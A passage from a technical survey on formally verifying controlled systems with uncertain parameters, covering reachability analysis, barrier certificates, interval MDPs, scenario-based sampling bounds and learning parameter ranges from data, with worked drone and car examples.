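3. Compute the largest possible error anywhere in the enlarged set.
4. If that error is within the allowance, add its effect to the set and move to the next step. If not, split the starting set in two and repeat the procedure for each half.

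They also discard sets that lie within areas already covered, since otherwise every split would add to the work in all later steps.

Althoff and colleagues tested the method on a chain of water tanks, each draining into the next, with a controlled inflow into the first. The outflow coefficient of each tank was uncertain by 0.7%, and each could change over time independently of the others. The computation took 26 seconds for 6 tanks and 796 seconds for 30, compared with 18 and 704 seconds when the coefficients were known exactly. The uncertainty thus added little computation time, but the test does not show how much wider ranges would add. They warn that the method can get stuck on strongly nonlinear systems, such as chaotic ones.

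The method lets parameters change over time, so it would give the same false alarm at the drone's gate. One remedy is to add the parameter to the state, with a rate of change of zero. Uncertainty about the parameter then becomes uncertainty about the initial state, so a program that tracks how later states depend on the initial state also tracks how they depend on the parameter. Adding the parameter makes a linear system nonlinear, because a·x is now a product of two state variables.

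### The unknown as an opponent

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from a set of unsafe states. It treats the motion as a game between the controller, which tries to avoid those states, and an opponent, which controls everything unknown. The result is the backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which the opponent can force the system into an unsafe state within the time limit. From any state outside the tube, the controller can keep the system safe for that long.

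Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, explain the computation. It starts from a function l(x) that is zero or negative in dangerous states and positive elsewhere, such as the distance to an obstacle. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that the system will meet between time t and the deadline T if both sides play as well as they can. It has to satisfy two conditions:

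V(x, T) = l(x)
min( ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V(x, t) ) = 0

In the second condition, ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state, and H describes the players' moves:

H = max over u ( min over d ( ∇V · f(x, u, d) ) )

Here f gives the rate of change of the state for a command u and an opponent's choice d, and ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The second condition means that V never exceeds the current l and stays constant under best play while it is below the current l. The backward reachable tube is the set of states with V ≤ 0.

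The braking car is simple enough to solve by hand. The function l is the distance to the obstacle, 40 − s, where s is the position. The car only ever brakes fully, so the controller has no choice to make, and the opponent picks the friction between 0.4 and 0.8. If there is enough time to stop, the value is

V = 40 − s − v²/(2 × 0.4 × g)

The worst friction is always 0.4. At this value, V stays constant while the car brakes, as the condition requires. At the start, the car is moving at 20 m/s and V is −11 m, so the car is in the tube. Forty meters from the obstacle, the car is safe at speeds below 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h.

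Few systems have such a formula. In general, a computer calculates V on a grid of states whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Althoff and colleagues note the same growth in methods that divide the state space into fixed regions, since w segments per dimension give wⁿ regions in n dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, the car needs 10,000 grid points. A drone described by three positions and three speeds needs a trillion, and adding its tilt angles and rotation rates raises that to 10²⁴. The opponent may also change the friction at every moment, which causes false alarms if the friction is really fixed. Making a fixed parameter a state variable avoids this but multiplies the number of grid points by another 100.

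In return, the method makes no assumption about the shape of the set and handles general nonlinear equations. Lin and colleagues argue that this makes it less conservative than methods based on zonotopes or boxes. They use it to check camera-based controllers. The standard game assumes that the controller knows the true state, so they fix the controller in advance and let the opponent choose both the disturbances and the errors in the controller's state estimate. In one of their cases, an aircraft taxies at 5 m/s along a centerline while a neural network estimates its position and heading from images from a wing-mounted camera.

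### One function in place of a set

A barrier certificate proves safety without computing any reachable set. It is a function B of the state that has to meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every allowed initial state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every dangerous state.
3. ∇B · f(x, p) ≤ 0 for every state x and every parameter value p, so B never increases along any motion.

A system that starts with B at or below zero can then never reach a state where B is positive. This guarantee holds for all time unless the designer sets a time limit.

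For the braking car, let friction range from 0.55 to 0.8. The following function works:

B = s + v²/(2 × 0.55 × g) − 39

At the start, B is 37.1 − 39 = −1.9. At the obstacle or beyond it, s is at least 40, so B is at least 1. While the car brakes with friction μ, B changes at a rate of v·(1 − μ/0.55), which is never positive when μ is at least 0.55. The proof therefore covers every friction value of at least 0.55. It also covers friction that changes during the stop but stays in that range, because the third condition applies to each moment separately. If friction can be as low as 0.4, no barrier certificate can exist, because at 0.4 the car hits the obstacle.

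A certificate that doesn't depend on the parameter remains valid even if the parameter changes over time, so it can't prove the drone safe at the gate, where a changing value of a would cause a collision. As before, the solution is to make the parameter part of the state, so that B can depend on it.

Finding B is the hard part. A common approach assumes that B is a polynomial with unknown coefficients. A program then looks for coefficients that make the expressions in the three conditions sums of squares, which can't be negative. This search is a convex optimization problem, so computers can solve it reliably for moderate sizes. The method works directly only for polynomial equations of motion, and it may fail to find a certificate even when the system is safe.

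### Noise and unknown parameters together

Gusts make the next state random, and an unknown payload makes the probability of each next state uncertain. One way to handle both is to cut the state space into cells and build a Markov decision process (MDP) with one state per cell. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system is, so each probability becomes a range and the model becomes an interval MDP.

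*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a car with noisy steering that has to reach one corner of an area while avoiding obstacles. The model uses exact values for the car's physical parameters. In earlier versions of the method, each action of the interval MDP stood for a single command. Here an action stands for a set of similar commands, so the probability ranges have to cover every command in the set as well as every state in the cell. The car can then choose among these commands while driving, for example to save energy, and the guarantee holds whichever it picks. In the paper's experiments, the guaranteed probability of success was slightly lower than with single commands.

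An unknown parameter widens the ranges further. Suppose the drone's offset after one second is a·x plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and a post stands 0.6 m to the right of the line. The probability of ending up beyond the post depends on the cell and on what is known about a:

| Current offset | a is exactly 0.5 | a is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell from 0.9 to 1.1 m | 0.07 to 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.73 |
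| Cell from 0.98 to 1.02 m | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.55 |
| Exactly 1 m | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.50 |

Smaller cells remove the uncertainty that the cells cause, but not the uncertainty about a. Only a better measurement of the payload would narrow the last range.

The guarantee for the interval MDP holds for the real system if each range contains the true probability for every state in the cell and every parameter value in the region. Robust value iteration can then find a policy and a lower bound on its probability of success. As with the drone in the street, the ranges are independent, so the analysis allows a different payload in every cell, and the bound may be far too low for a fixed payload. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does for the grids of the Hamilton–Jacobi method.

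### Neural-network controllers

A reachability program has to bound a neural network's output for a whole set of inputs. If it keeps only the range of the output, it loses the information about how the command depends on the state. For example, suppose a network with one neuron steers the drone back to its line with the command −max(0, x − 0.2). The offset x is between 0.8 and 1.2 metres, and the drone moves by m times the command, where m depends on the payload and lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

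The command ranges from −1 to −0.6. If the program combines this range with the ranges of m and x separately, it calculates a new offset between −0.4 and 0.72 m. If it keeps the command as the linear expression 0.2 − x, which is exact here, it calculates a new offset between 0 and 0.4 m. With a post 0.25 m to the left of the line, the first calculation reports a collision and the second proves that there is none.

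A program can enclose a larger network between two linear functions, even though the network isn't exactly linear over a set of inputs. A method called CROWN computes such bounds by working backwards from the network's output. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, combine it with Taylor models, which describe the state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval for everything the polynomial leaves out. Their program bounds the controller's command for the current set, moves the set forward until the next command, then repeats. It runs on graphics processors, fast enough for a robot to use it while planning. They also use it in training to penalize controllers and learned models that lead to large reachable sets. They tested it on a quadrotor, a robot that pushes objects, and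 systems with up to 72 dimensions.

Their guarantees cover errors in the starting state but assume that the equations of motion are known. An unknown mass could be treated as an extra state variable that never changes. The controller would not observe this variable, so it would have to work for every mass in the range, just as one policy must work for both winds in the valley example.

Lin and colleagues handle neural controllers differently. At each point of the grid, a verification program finds the range of commands that the network could give for all possible errors in its state estimate. The opponent can then pick any command in that range. This can make the opponent too strong, because some of those commands may not occur, but it can't cause the analysis to miss a danger.

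### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition between verification programs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes its results for nonlinear systems, where six programs worked on seven problems. The organizers don't rank the programs.

In one problem, two oscillators pull on each other with a strength b, which is fixed but unknown, between 1 and 3. Their starting positions and speeds are also known only to lie within given ranges. The programs have to prove that neither speed reaches 2.75 within 7 time units.

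| Program | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | Taylor models | 0.4 s |
| PRoTECT | Barrier certificate | 338 s |
| CORA | Zonotopes and polynomial sets | 571 s |
| DynIbex | Interval methods with splitting | 1,028 s |
| KeYmaera X | Theorem prover | 6 s, only for b = 1 and the first 0.1 time units |
| Ariadne | Rigorous numerical integration | Did not finish |

JuliaReach was more than 800 times as fast as the next fastest program that solved the full problem. CORA had to split the starting set into 13 parts and artificially shrink the sets along the way, because the error would otherwise have made them grow out of control. DynIbex needed 363 simulations and checked only the extreme values of one starting quantity at a time, which its developers call a partial worst-case analysis, so its result is weaker than a proof for the whole starting set. PRoTECT's certificate holds up to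 a numerical tolerance of one in ten million.

Another problem concerns a car that follows a planned path through traffic. Small disturbances act on its steering and acceleration and may change arbitrarily at any time. CORA took 152 seconds to prove that the car avoids collisions, and DynIbex took 573. JuliaReach took 32 seconds, but it doesn't support disturbances that change over time, so it treated them as unknown constants. The competition lists this run as verified. But the run covers a smaller set of motions than the problem describes, so it would miss a collision that happens only when a disturbance pushes the car first one way and then the other.

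A proof can also cover all parameter values without computing any sets. In a third problem, a chemical reaction converts three substances into each other, and one task is to show that the sum of their concentrations stays constant. The four set-based programs, which also computed the concentrations over time, took between 25 seconds and almost two hours for each of three choices of the reaction rates. KeYmaera X proved in 0.2 seconds that the sum stays constant for every possible choice of the rates. The three rates of change add up to zero for any parameter values, because whatever one substance loses, another gains. The speeds of the two oscillators follow no such simple law, and KeYmaera X needed 54 million proof steps to cover their first 0.1 time units with a single value of b.

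## Sampling the parameters to bound the share of models that pass

The methods in the last three sections try to prove that a limit holds for every parameter value in a region, so one bad value is enough to make the answer "no". The drone in the street has a worst-case crash probability of 0.175, so no method can prove a limit of 0.17 for every value, even though most of the family meets it. The satisfaction probability measures how much of the family meets the limit, but computing it also requires a distribution over the parameter values.

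Suppose all values of p from 0.3 to 0.6 and of q from 0.6 to 0.7 are equally likely. A model violates the limit if p(1−p) is larger than 0.17/q. Since p(1−p) never exceeds 0.25, this can only happen when q is above 0.68. The failing values of p then form an interval around 0.5 with width √(1 − 0.68/q). At q = 0.7, the interval runs from 0.415 to 0.585. Integrating this width over q gives an area of 0.00227, out of 0.03 for the whole region, so 7.6% of the models fail and 92.4% pass.

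Calculating the share exactly requires the solution function, which is too long to write down for many larger models. Badings and colleagues consider this infeasible in general and estimate the share from random samples instead. They need only a source of samples, such as weather records, and not a formula for the distribution. The set of passing parameter values can have any shape. In one of their examples, a chain with a single parameter v between 0 and 1 meets its limit when v is between 0.13 and 0.525, and again when v is at least 0.89. If all values are equally likely, the share is 0.505. Random samples fall in each interval with the right probability, so the estimate doesn't require knowing where the intervals end.

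### Drawing values and counting violations

The method has four steps:

1. Draw N parameter values independently from the distribution.
2. Insert each value into the parametric model, which gives N ordinary Markov chains or MDPs.
3. Run a model checker on each of them and compare the result with the limit.
4. Count the violations and turn the count into a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, for a chosen confidence β.

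The confidence accounts for chance in the first step. The sample may contain too few failing models, which makes the bound too high. At a confidence of 0.999, each run of the whole procedure has a probability of at most 0.001 of producing a bound that is too high.

The last step uses the scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed for control design in the 2000s. Finding the smallest limit that every model in a family meets is an optimization problem with infinitely many constraints, one for each model. The scenario approach keeps only the constraints for the N sampled models, called scenarios. The smallest limit that all N models meet is the largest of their probabilities, and the theory bounds the share of the whole family that exceeds this limit.

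If the engineers set the limit this way, after sampling, every sample passes by construction. Badings and colleagues show that the share of the family that meets the limit is then at least (1−β)^(1/N), with confidence β. For example, if all models are ranked from safest to most dangerous, a single draw from the most dangerous 1% makes the limit high enough to cover the other 99%. A claim of 99% can therefore be wrong only if all N draws miss that 1%, which has probability 0.99^N. For 688 draws this is 0.00099, so 688 samples give a share of 99% at confidence 0.999.

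The formula gives the following sample sizes when every sample passes:

| Share to guarantee | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.999 | Confidence 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 66 | 132 |
| 99% | 230 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 6,905 | 13,809 |

Reducing the chance of a wrong bound from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed, but reducing the share of models that may fail by a factor of ten takes ten times as many samples.

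For the drone in the street, the largest crash probability among 688 parameter draws exceeds 0.1747 about half the time. If the largest were 0.1747, the engineers could state with confidence 0.999 that at least 99% of the family crashes with probability at most 0.1747. That bound is nearly the worst case of 0.175, and they can't work out from it what share of the family has a crash probability of at most 0.17.

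### A limit fixed in advance

Usually someone has set the limit beforehand, and some samples violate it. With k violations among N draws, Badings and colleagues take as the lower bound the number t that solves

Σ C(N, i) · (1−t)^i · t^(N−i) = (1−β)/N, with i running from 0 to k.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N draws. The left side is the probability of at most k violations if the true share of passing models were t. With 20 violations in 100 draws, the share is at least 0.654 at confidence 0.9 and 0.622 at confidence 0.99. With the same proportion of violations in only 10 draws, the bounds drop to 0.388 and 0.282.

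In the street example, 7.6% of draws violate the limit of 0.17 on average. Typical results at confidence 0.999 would be:

| Draws | Violations | Share is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.748 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 0.877 |
| 10,000 | 756 | 0.910 |

The bounds approach the true share of 0.924 slowly. Counting passes instead of violations gives an upper bound. The same 1,000 draws show that at least 4.2% of the models fail, so the share that passes is at most 0.958.

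The right side includes a division by N because the number of violations is unknown before sampling, and the proof makes the bound hold for all possible numbers at once. An earlier conference version, *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), used a formula without this division. Badings and colleagues report that the earlier version contained a technical error, and that the corrected bound is slightly more conservative. The corrected bound is somewhat more cautious than necessary when the limit is fixed in advance, because each draw is then a pass-or-fail trial. For 20 violations in 100 draws at confidence 0.99, the standard exact bound for such trials gives 0.69, compared with 0.622 from the corrected bound.

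### Why the size of the model doesn't matter

Neither formula contains the number of states or parameters. However large the model, each draw contributes one number, which is either within the limit or not. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the general rule that the number of samples the scenario approach needs grows in proportion to the number of quantities to be optimized. Here the limit is the only such quantity.

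Engineers can need many more samples if they want to know how the result varies with the parameters, not just the share of models that pass. Liu, Turrini and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models*, fit a simple polynomial to the solution function of a parametric Markov chain. With high confidence, the polynomial is within a known margin of the true function for all but a small share ε of the parameter values. The fit must optimize every coefficient of the polynomial, so more coefficients require more samples. By a sample-size formula that Chi and colleagues use for the same purpose, a quadratic polynomial with ε = 0.01 and confidence 0.999 needs about 2,800 samples for two parameters, 14,800 for ten and 81 million for 900. Chi and colleagues also found that with the prescribed sample sizes the polynomial can follow the samples too closely and be inaccurate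 elsewhere. Their experiments therefore use a modified fit, which they check with fresh samples.

The time per sample still depends on the model, because a model checker has to solve the model for each sampled set of parameter values. Badings and colleagues tested nine benchmark models with between 272 and 8.4 million states. A thousand samples took between 0.1 and 157 seconds. The slowest model was a circuit with 866,000 states, not the largest model.

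The baseline was parameter lifting, which left about 5% of each parameter space undecided on these benchmarks. With 25,000 samples and a confidence of 0.9999, the lower bounds on the passing and failing shares left between 2% and 3.6% unaccounted for. So sampling can measure a share at least as precisely as lifting did here, but it doesn't show which parameter values pass. Lifting does show this, and its results don't depend on a confidence level, but it works only for models with few parameters.

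A slightly weaker claim can have much higher confidence. For one of these benchmarks, a smaller circuit model, lifting had found that 73.3% of the parameter space fails, and the samples confirmed this figure with a confidence of only 0.975. Lowering the claim to 73.27% raised the confidence to 0.9999.

Testers can also use random draws only to find failures. If a share m of the family violates a requirement, k independent draws all miss the violation with probability (1−m)^k. For the drone in the street, 59 draws include a violation of the 0.17 limit with probability 0.99. Chi and colleagues extend this to several requirements. The expected number of violations still undiscovered after k draws is the sum of the terms (1−m)^k, one for each requirement, even when the failing regions overlap and a single draw exposes several violations. With three requirements that fail on 7.6%, 2% and 1% of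 the family, an expected 0.05 violations remain undiscovered after 300 draws. Chi and colleagues add that an engineer who wants only one counterexample for each requirement can search the suspect regions directly.

### The drone in the valley

For their main case study, Badings and colleagues return to the drone that carries a payload across a valley. They divide the valley into a three-dimensional grid. In each step the drone chooses one of six directions and moves one cell. The wind may then push it one cell further, with a probability that depends on the wind speed. The model has about 10,000 states. Its 900 parameters describe how the weather affects the drone in different zones and how the weather changes during the day. The drone has to reach its target while avoiding obstacles, with probability at least 0.9.

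The researchers compared three distributions over the weather and drew 5,000 parameter values from each. (One sentence in their text gives 1,000, but the table of results gives 5,000, and with 1,000 the two bounds in each row would be about twice as far apart.) At a confidence of 0.9999, they found:

| Weather | Share of days that pass is at least | Share of days that fail is at least |
|---|---|---|
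| All conditions equally likely | 0.906 | 0.054 |
| Northward push twice as likely | 0.770 | 0.168 |
| Westward push twice as likely | 0.768 | 0.169 |

Sampling, model checking and computing the bounds took 9.5 minutes on average for 5,000 samples.

Besides the chance of success within a day and the share of days that pass, each result involves a third probability, the confidence of 0.9999, which is taken over the 5,000 random draws. If the weather follows the first distribution, the drone succeeds on a random day with probability at least 0.9 × 0.906, or about 0.815.

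The 2019 version of the study used a model with 2,500 parameters and 266,880 states, and made the favored wind directions five times as likely as the others. The shares were 0.86, 0.78 and 0.75, but they came from 1,000 samples and the formula that Badings and colleagues later replaced. In both versions the researchers chose the distributions, so the results don't describe the weather in any real valley. The bound depends strongly on the distribution, and making one wind direction twice as likely lowered it by almost 14 percentage points.

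### A new policy each day or one policy for all days

These shares apply to an operator who sees each day's weather and may choose a different policy every day. In the plots by Badings and colleagues, the drone flies directly to the target when all conditions are equally likely, and keeps away from an obstacle when the wind tends to push the drone toward it.

Seeing the weather before choosing a route can change the satisfaction probability. In the two-route valley from the first section, suppose that both winds are equally common and the requirement is again 0.9. An operator who sees the wind meets the requirement every day, so the satisfaction probability is 1. A drone that always takes the same route meets it on half of the days, and one that tosses a coin never does. For any fixed policy that can't observe the wind, the satisfaction probability is at most 0.5.

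Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) study the case of a single policy in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. They also drop the assumption that every sampled model is known exactly. Badings and colleagues know each model because they insert the drawn parameter value into a known formula. Schnitzer and colleagues can only fly the drone in an environment and record what happens, and they may never learn the parameter values or the transition probabilities.

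This leaves two layers of uncertainty. The environments are a random sample from an unknown distribution, and each sampled environment is known only through a limited number of recorded runs. The method deals with them as follows:

1. Split the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set.
2. Learn one policy from the training set. One of their two methods estimates an interval model for each environment, merges them all into a single wider interval model, and computes the policy that is best in the worst case.
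3. For each environment in the verification set, learn an interval model that contains the true model with high confidence, and compute the policy's worst performance in it.
4. Take the lowest of these results as the guaranteed performance.
5. Bound the risk, which is the probability that the policy performs worse than this in a new environment.

The verification environments play no part in training, so they can't make the policy look better than it is.

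The last step uses the results from step 3, each of which is a valid lower bound only with high probability. In the experiments, each of the 300 interval models had a one in 10,000 chance of missing the true model. The probability that all 300 are correct is therefore only about 0.97, below the overall confidence of 0.99 that the researchers wanted. Their theorem allows a few of the interval models to be wrong and counts their environments as violating the guarantee. This greatly reduces the loss of confidence while raising the risk bound only slightly.

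For a drone model with 4,096 states and 15 parameters, the method guaranteed a success probability of 0.7100. The policy's true success probability in the worst sampled environment, which the algorithm couldn't see, was 0.7110. The risk bound was 0.027, so with confidence 0.99, the policy should do worse than the guarantee in at most 2.7% of new environments. It did worse in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments.

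Most of the difference between the bound of 0.027 and the measured risk of 0.003 arises because the bound has to hold in 99% of experiments. On average, a new environment is worse than the worst of 300 earlier ones about once in 301 times, or 0.33%, which is close to the measured risk. By the formula of Badings and colleagues, the bound would be 0.015 if the 300 environments were known exactly, so the second layer of uncertainty accounts for the rest.

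With 300 verification environments, the risk bound was 0.027 for every benchmark, from a chain with 7 states to the drone. For a network protocol with 80,980 states, the researchers used only 150 environments, and the bound roughly doubled to 0.055. Leaving out the worst few environments raises the guaranteed performance but also the risk. For the drone, leaving out the five worst raised the risk bound to 0.052 and the measured risk to 0.023.

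A policy with this kind of certificate isn't necessarily good. On a model of a semi-autonomous vehicle, the policy from the interval models had a guaranteed success probability of 0.7767, while a policy from reinforcement learning had a guarantee of only 0.0002 with the same risk bound.

Schnitzer and colleagues note that the best policy for each environment gives an upper limit on what any single policy can achieve. The system can also choose among a small set of policies while it operates, which is a compromise between using one policy everywhere and using the best policy for each environment. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) motivate this approach in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* by observing that the hardest environments largely determine a single robust policy, even if they are unlikely or a few observations would rule them out. In their example,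 an actuator slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1, and a controller calibrated for slip c succeeds with probability 1 − (p−c)². The best single calibration is 0.5, and in the worst case its success probability is 1/4 lower than that of a controller that knows p. With calibrations for 0, 0.5 and 1, the gap is at most 1/16, and with five calibrations it is at most 1/64.

These figures assume that the system picks the best calibration, and they don't count what it loses while finding it. Checking how much a given set of policies can lose is also hard. It belongs to the same complexity class as verification over all values of shared parameters, even when the uncertainty in each state and action is independent of the others.

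### When the samples don't match the future

The theorems hold for any distribution, but they assume that the samples are drawn independently from the distribution the system will later face. This assumption may fail if the system moves to a new place, or if the climate or traffic changes where it already operates.

The share of models that meet the limit of 0.17 can fall sharply even if the parameters never leave the region. If the probability p of a gust in the street always lies between 0.45 and 0.55, instead of anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, the share falls from 92.4% to 82.3%. If p and q are always at their worst values, it falls to zero. The guarantee that the crash probability is at most 0.175 still holds in both cases.

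If the shift is small, the guarantee weakens only a little. Suppose the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of parameter values, is at most ρ. The passing values are one such set, so the share that passes can't fall by more than ρ. With ρ = 0.05, the bound of 0.906 for the valley would become 0.856. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) contains a theorem of the same form for conformal prediction, a related method that sets an error threshold from past samples. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives weather and traffic as examples of what may change after deployment, and notes that robust versions of the method remain useful when the shift is small.

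Total variation is a poor measure when every value moves by a small amount. Two narrow distributions that don't overlap have the maximum distance of 1, even if they lie right next to each other. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far the probability has to move. In *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach*, Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues (2025) extend scenario guarantees to shifts of limited Wasserstein distance and to errors in the samples. They study a car park that uses the batteries of parked electric cars as an energy store.

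For a parametric model, one way to protect against small movements in the parameters is to check a small box around each sample. Suppose the true p and q may each differ by up to 0.01 from the values the records suggest. In the street example, for 84% of the region, the whole box around the sample meets the limit of 0.17, and this share remains valid however the values move within their boxes. Parameter lifting can check such boxes quickly because they are small. Neither approach helps if the new distribution is largely unrelated to the old one, since the samples then contain no information about it.

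The assumption that samples are independent is a problem mainly when they are consecutive records. Suppose 688 days of weather all pass, but the weather comes in spells of about a week. The record then contains only about 98 independent observations, and the share guaranteed to pass at confidence 0.999 is 93% instead of 99%. Pantazis and colleagues treat the data from different days as independent because departures on one day have little to do with those on the same weekday a week later. They allow any dependence between the hours of a single day.

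An engineer can avoid the problem by fitting a distribution to the records and drawing independent samples from it by computer. The confidence then accounts only for the randomness of those draws. A million samples from a distribution fitted to thirty days of weather will give a very precise bound for the fitted distribution, but that bound may not hold for the real weather.

### Rare storms and worst cases

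A bound of 90.6% allows the drone to fail the requirement on up to 34 days a year. It doesn't limit how far the drone falls short on those days, when the best policy might succeed with probability 0.89 or 0.1.

How serious this is depends on what the operator can observe. In the valley study, the operator knows the weather before take-off, so they can use a model checker each morning to see whether any policy reaches 0.9 and ground the drone if none does. The share then measures how often the drone is available, and rare storms lead to lost deliveries rather than lost drones. A system that can't recognize a bad environment can't avoid it this way. In the study by Schnitzer and colleagues, the policy has no way to detect the 2.7% of environments outside the guarantee.

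Sampling can lower the bound on the share of models that fail, but a very low bound requires many samples. Showing with confidence 0.999 that at most one model in a million fails takes 6.9 million samples without a violation. That would take about nine days of computing at the speed of the valley study, or almost 19,000 years if each sample required a day of flying in real weather.

The argument for shares is that engineers can learn very little about a system from its worst case, as with the drone that fails only in a rare storm. Cubuktepe and colleagues add that a requirement over all values ignores any information about how likely each value is. Engineers who want a proof for every value may remove the storm from the region, but then they too have decided that it is too unlikely to matter, without stating how unlikely it is.

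A proof for every parameter value is a better choice than sampling when the worst case is not much worse than the typical one. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that exact methods, when they finish, give stronger information about a region. For the drone in the street, sampling can at best show that 92.4% of the models meet a limit of 0.17, and only if all parameter values are equally likely. Raising the limit to 0.176 allows a proof for every value, whatever the distribution.

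## Building the family of models from data

The last four sections took the ranges of the parameters, or a distribution over them, as given. In practice, engineers have to choose the ranges, usually from measurements, and if the true values lie outside them, the proofs don't apply to the real system.

### From counts to ranges

Suppose engineers record the wind in the drone's street and find a gust in 40% of the seconds. The true p is probably near 0.4, but they need a range that contains it with a stated confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, provides one. If p̂ is the observed share in n independent trials, then

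Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 trials, ε is 0.043, so p lies between 0.357 and 0.443. If the engineers know that q is exactly 0.7, the worst crash probability in this family is 0.443 × 0.557 × 0.7 = 0.173, which exceeds the limit of 0.17, so the check fails. With 10,000 trials, p is at most 0.414, the worst crash probability is 0.1698, and the check passes.

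Hoeffding's inequality ignores the fact that the observed share varies less when p is far from one half. The Wilson interval uses this and is tighter:

| Trials | Highest p (Hoeffding) | Worst crash probability | Highest p (Wilson) | Worst crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.443 | 0.1727 | 0.431 | 0.1716 |
| 5,000 | 0.419 | 0.1704 | 0.414 | 0.1698 |
| 10,000 | 0.414 | 0.1698 | 0.410 | 0.1693 |

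The check first passes at about 3,900 trials with Wilson's interval and about 7,700 with Hoeffding's. But Wilson's interval is an approximation, and for some values of p it excludes the true value slightly more often than it should. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed from exact binomial probabilities, never exceeds the allowed error rate, and here it is almost as narrow as Wilson's.

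The choice of interval matters far more for rare events. Suppose a component never fails in testing, and the engineers want to show with 95% confidence that it fails at most once in a million uses. That takes 3.7 million trials with the Clopper–Pearson interval and 1.8 trillion with Hoeffding's.

These figures assume an observed share of exactly 40%. If the true p is 0.4, the observed share in 10,000 trials will typically be off by about half a percentage point. The check with Hoeffding's range passes only if the share is at most 40.2%, which happens in about 65% of experiments, so a safe drone would fail the check in the other 35%.

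A model usually has many unknown transitions, and the guarantee relies on all their ranges being right at once. With 1,000 ranges at 95% confidence, about 50 would be wrong. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the usual remedy of dividing the allowed error equally among the transitions. The probability that at least one range is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, so it stays within 5%. Robust value iteration on the resulting interval model then gives a guarantee for the real system with 95% confidence.

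Dividing the allowed error probability among the transitions adds relatively few trials because the number needed depends on the logarithm of that probability. With Hoeffding's inequality and a total error probability of 5%, ranges of the same width need 2.9 times as many trials per transition for 1,000 transitions as for one, and 4.7 times as many for a million. Most of the data is needed because each state-action pair requires its own trials. If an action was never tried in a state, its transitions from that state get the range from 0 to 1.

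### Counting shared parameters once

Suppose the engineers record 1,000 seconds in the drone's first state and 400 in its second, with gusts in 40% of the seconds in each. If they compute a separate Hoeffding range for each state, giving each half of the allowed error, the worst-case crash probability is 0.211. But both states have the same p, so the engineers can add the counts and use 560 gusts in 1,400 trials. This is called pooling, or parameter tying, and it lowers the worst-case crash probability to 0.194.

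The interval model still treats the two states as independent. If p must have the same value in both states, the worst case falls to 0.172. Sharing p also reduces the number of trials needed to prove the limit of 0.17 from about 227,000 to about 7,700 pooled trials.

Pooling works only for transitions with identical formulas. Schnitzer and colleagues also combine data from transitions whose formulas differ but contain the same parameters. In their example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a message gets through is a known mixture of the two channel reliabilities, and the mixture depends on the rover's location.

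In a small example with made-up numbers, the probability at site A is 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of two channels, and the counts give a range of 0.70 to 0.74. At site B, the probability is 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂, with a range of 0.50 to 0.54. The rover has never been to site C, where both channels have equal weight. The formula for C is the average of the formulas for A and B, so the probability there must lie between 0.60 and 0.64. An ordinary interval model would give C a range of 0 to 1.

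The pairs (θ₁, θ₂) that satisfy all the ranges form a region, which contains the true pair with the chosen confidence. Finding the best policy against this region exactly is NP-hard in general, so the researchers compare three simplifications:

- They can draw a box around the region and compute every transition's range from the box. The box forgets how θ₁ and θ₂ are linked, so site C gets a range of 0.587 to 0.653.
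- They can compute each formula's lowest and highest value over the region itself, which takes two small optimization problems per formula. This gives the range of 0.60 to 0.64 for site C and produces an ordinary interval model.
- They can let the opponent pick a different point of the region for every state and action. This is the tightest of the three but requires an optimization problem at every step of value iteration.

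The researchers added these methods to PRISM and tested them on simulated systems whose true parameters they knew. For each system, they drew 100,000 random runs and used them to bound the performance of the best policy, with confidence 0.999. The table shows the bounds on its probability of success:

| Model | States | Pooling only | Each formula optimized over the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 5,463 | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
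| Same, larger grid | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Mars rover | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Same, larger grid | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |

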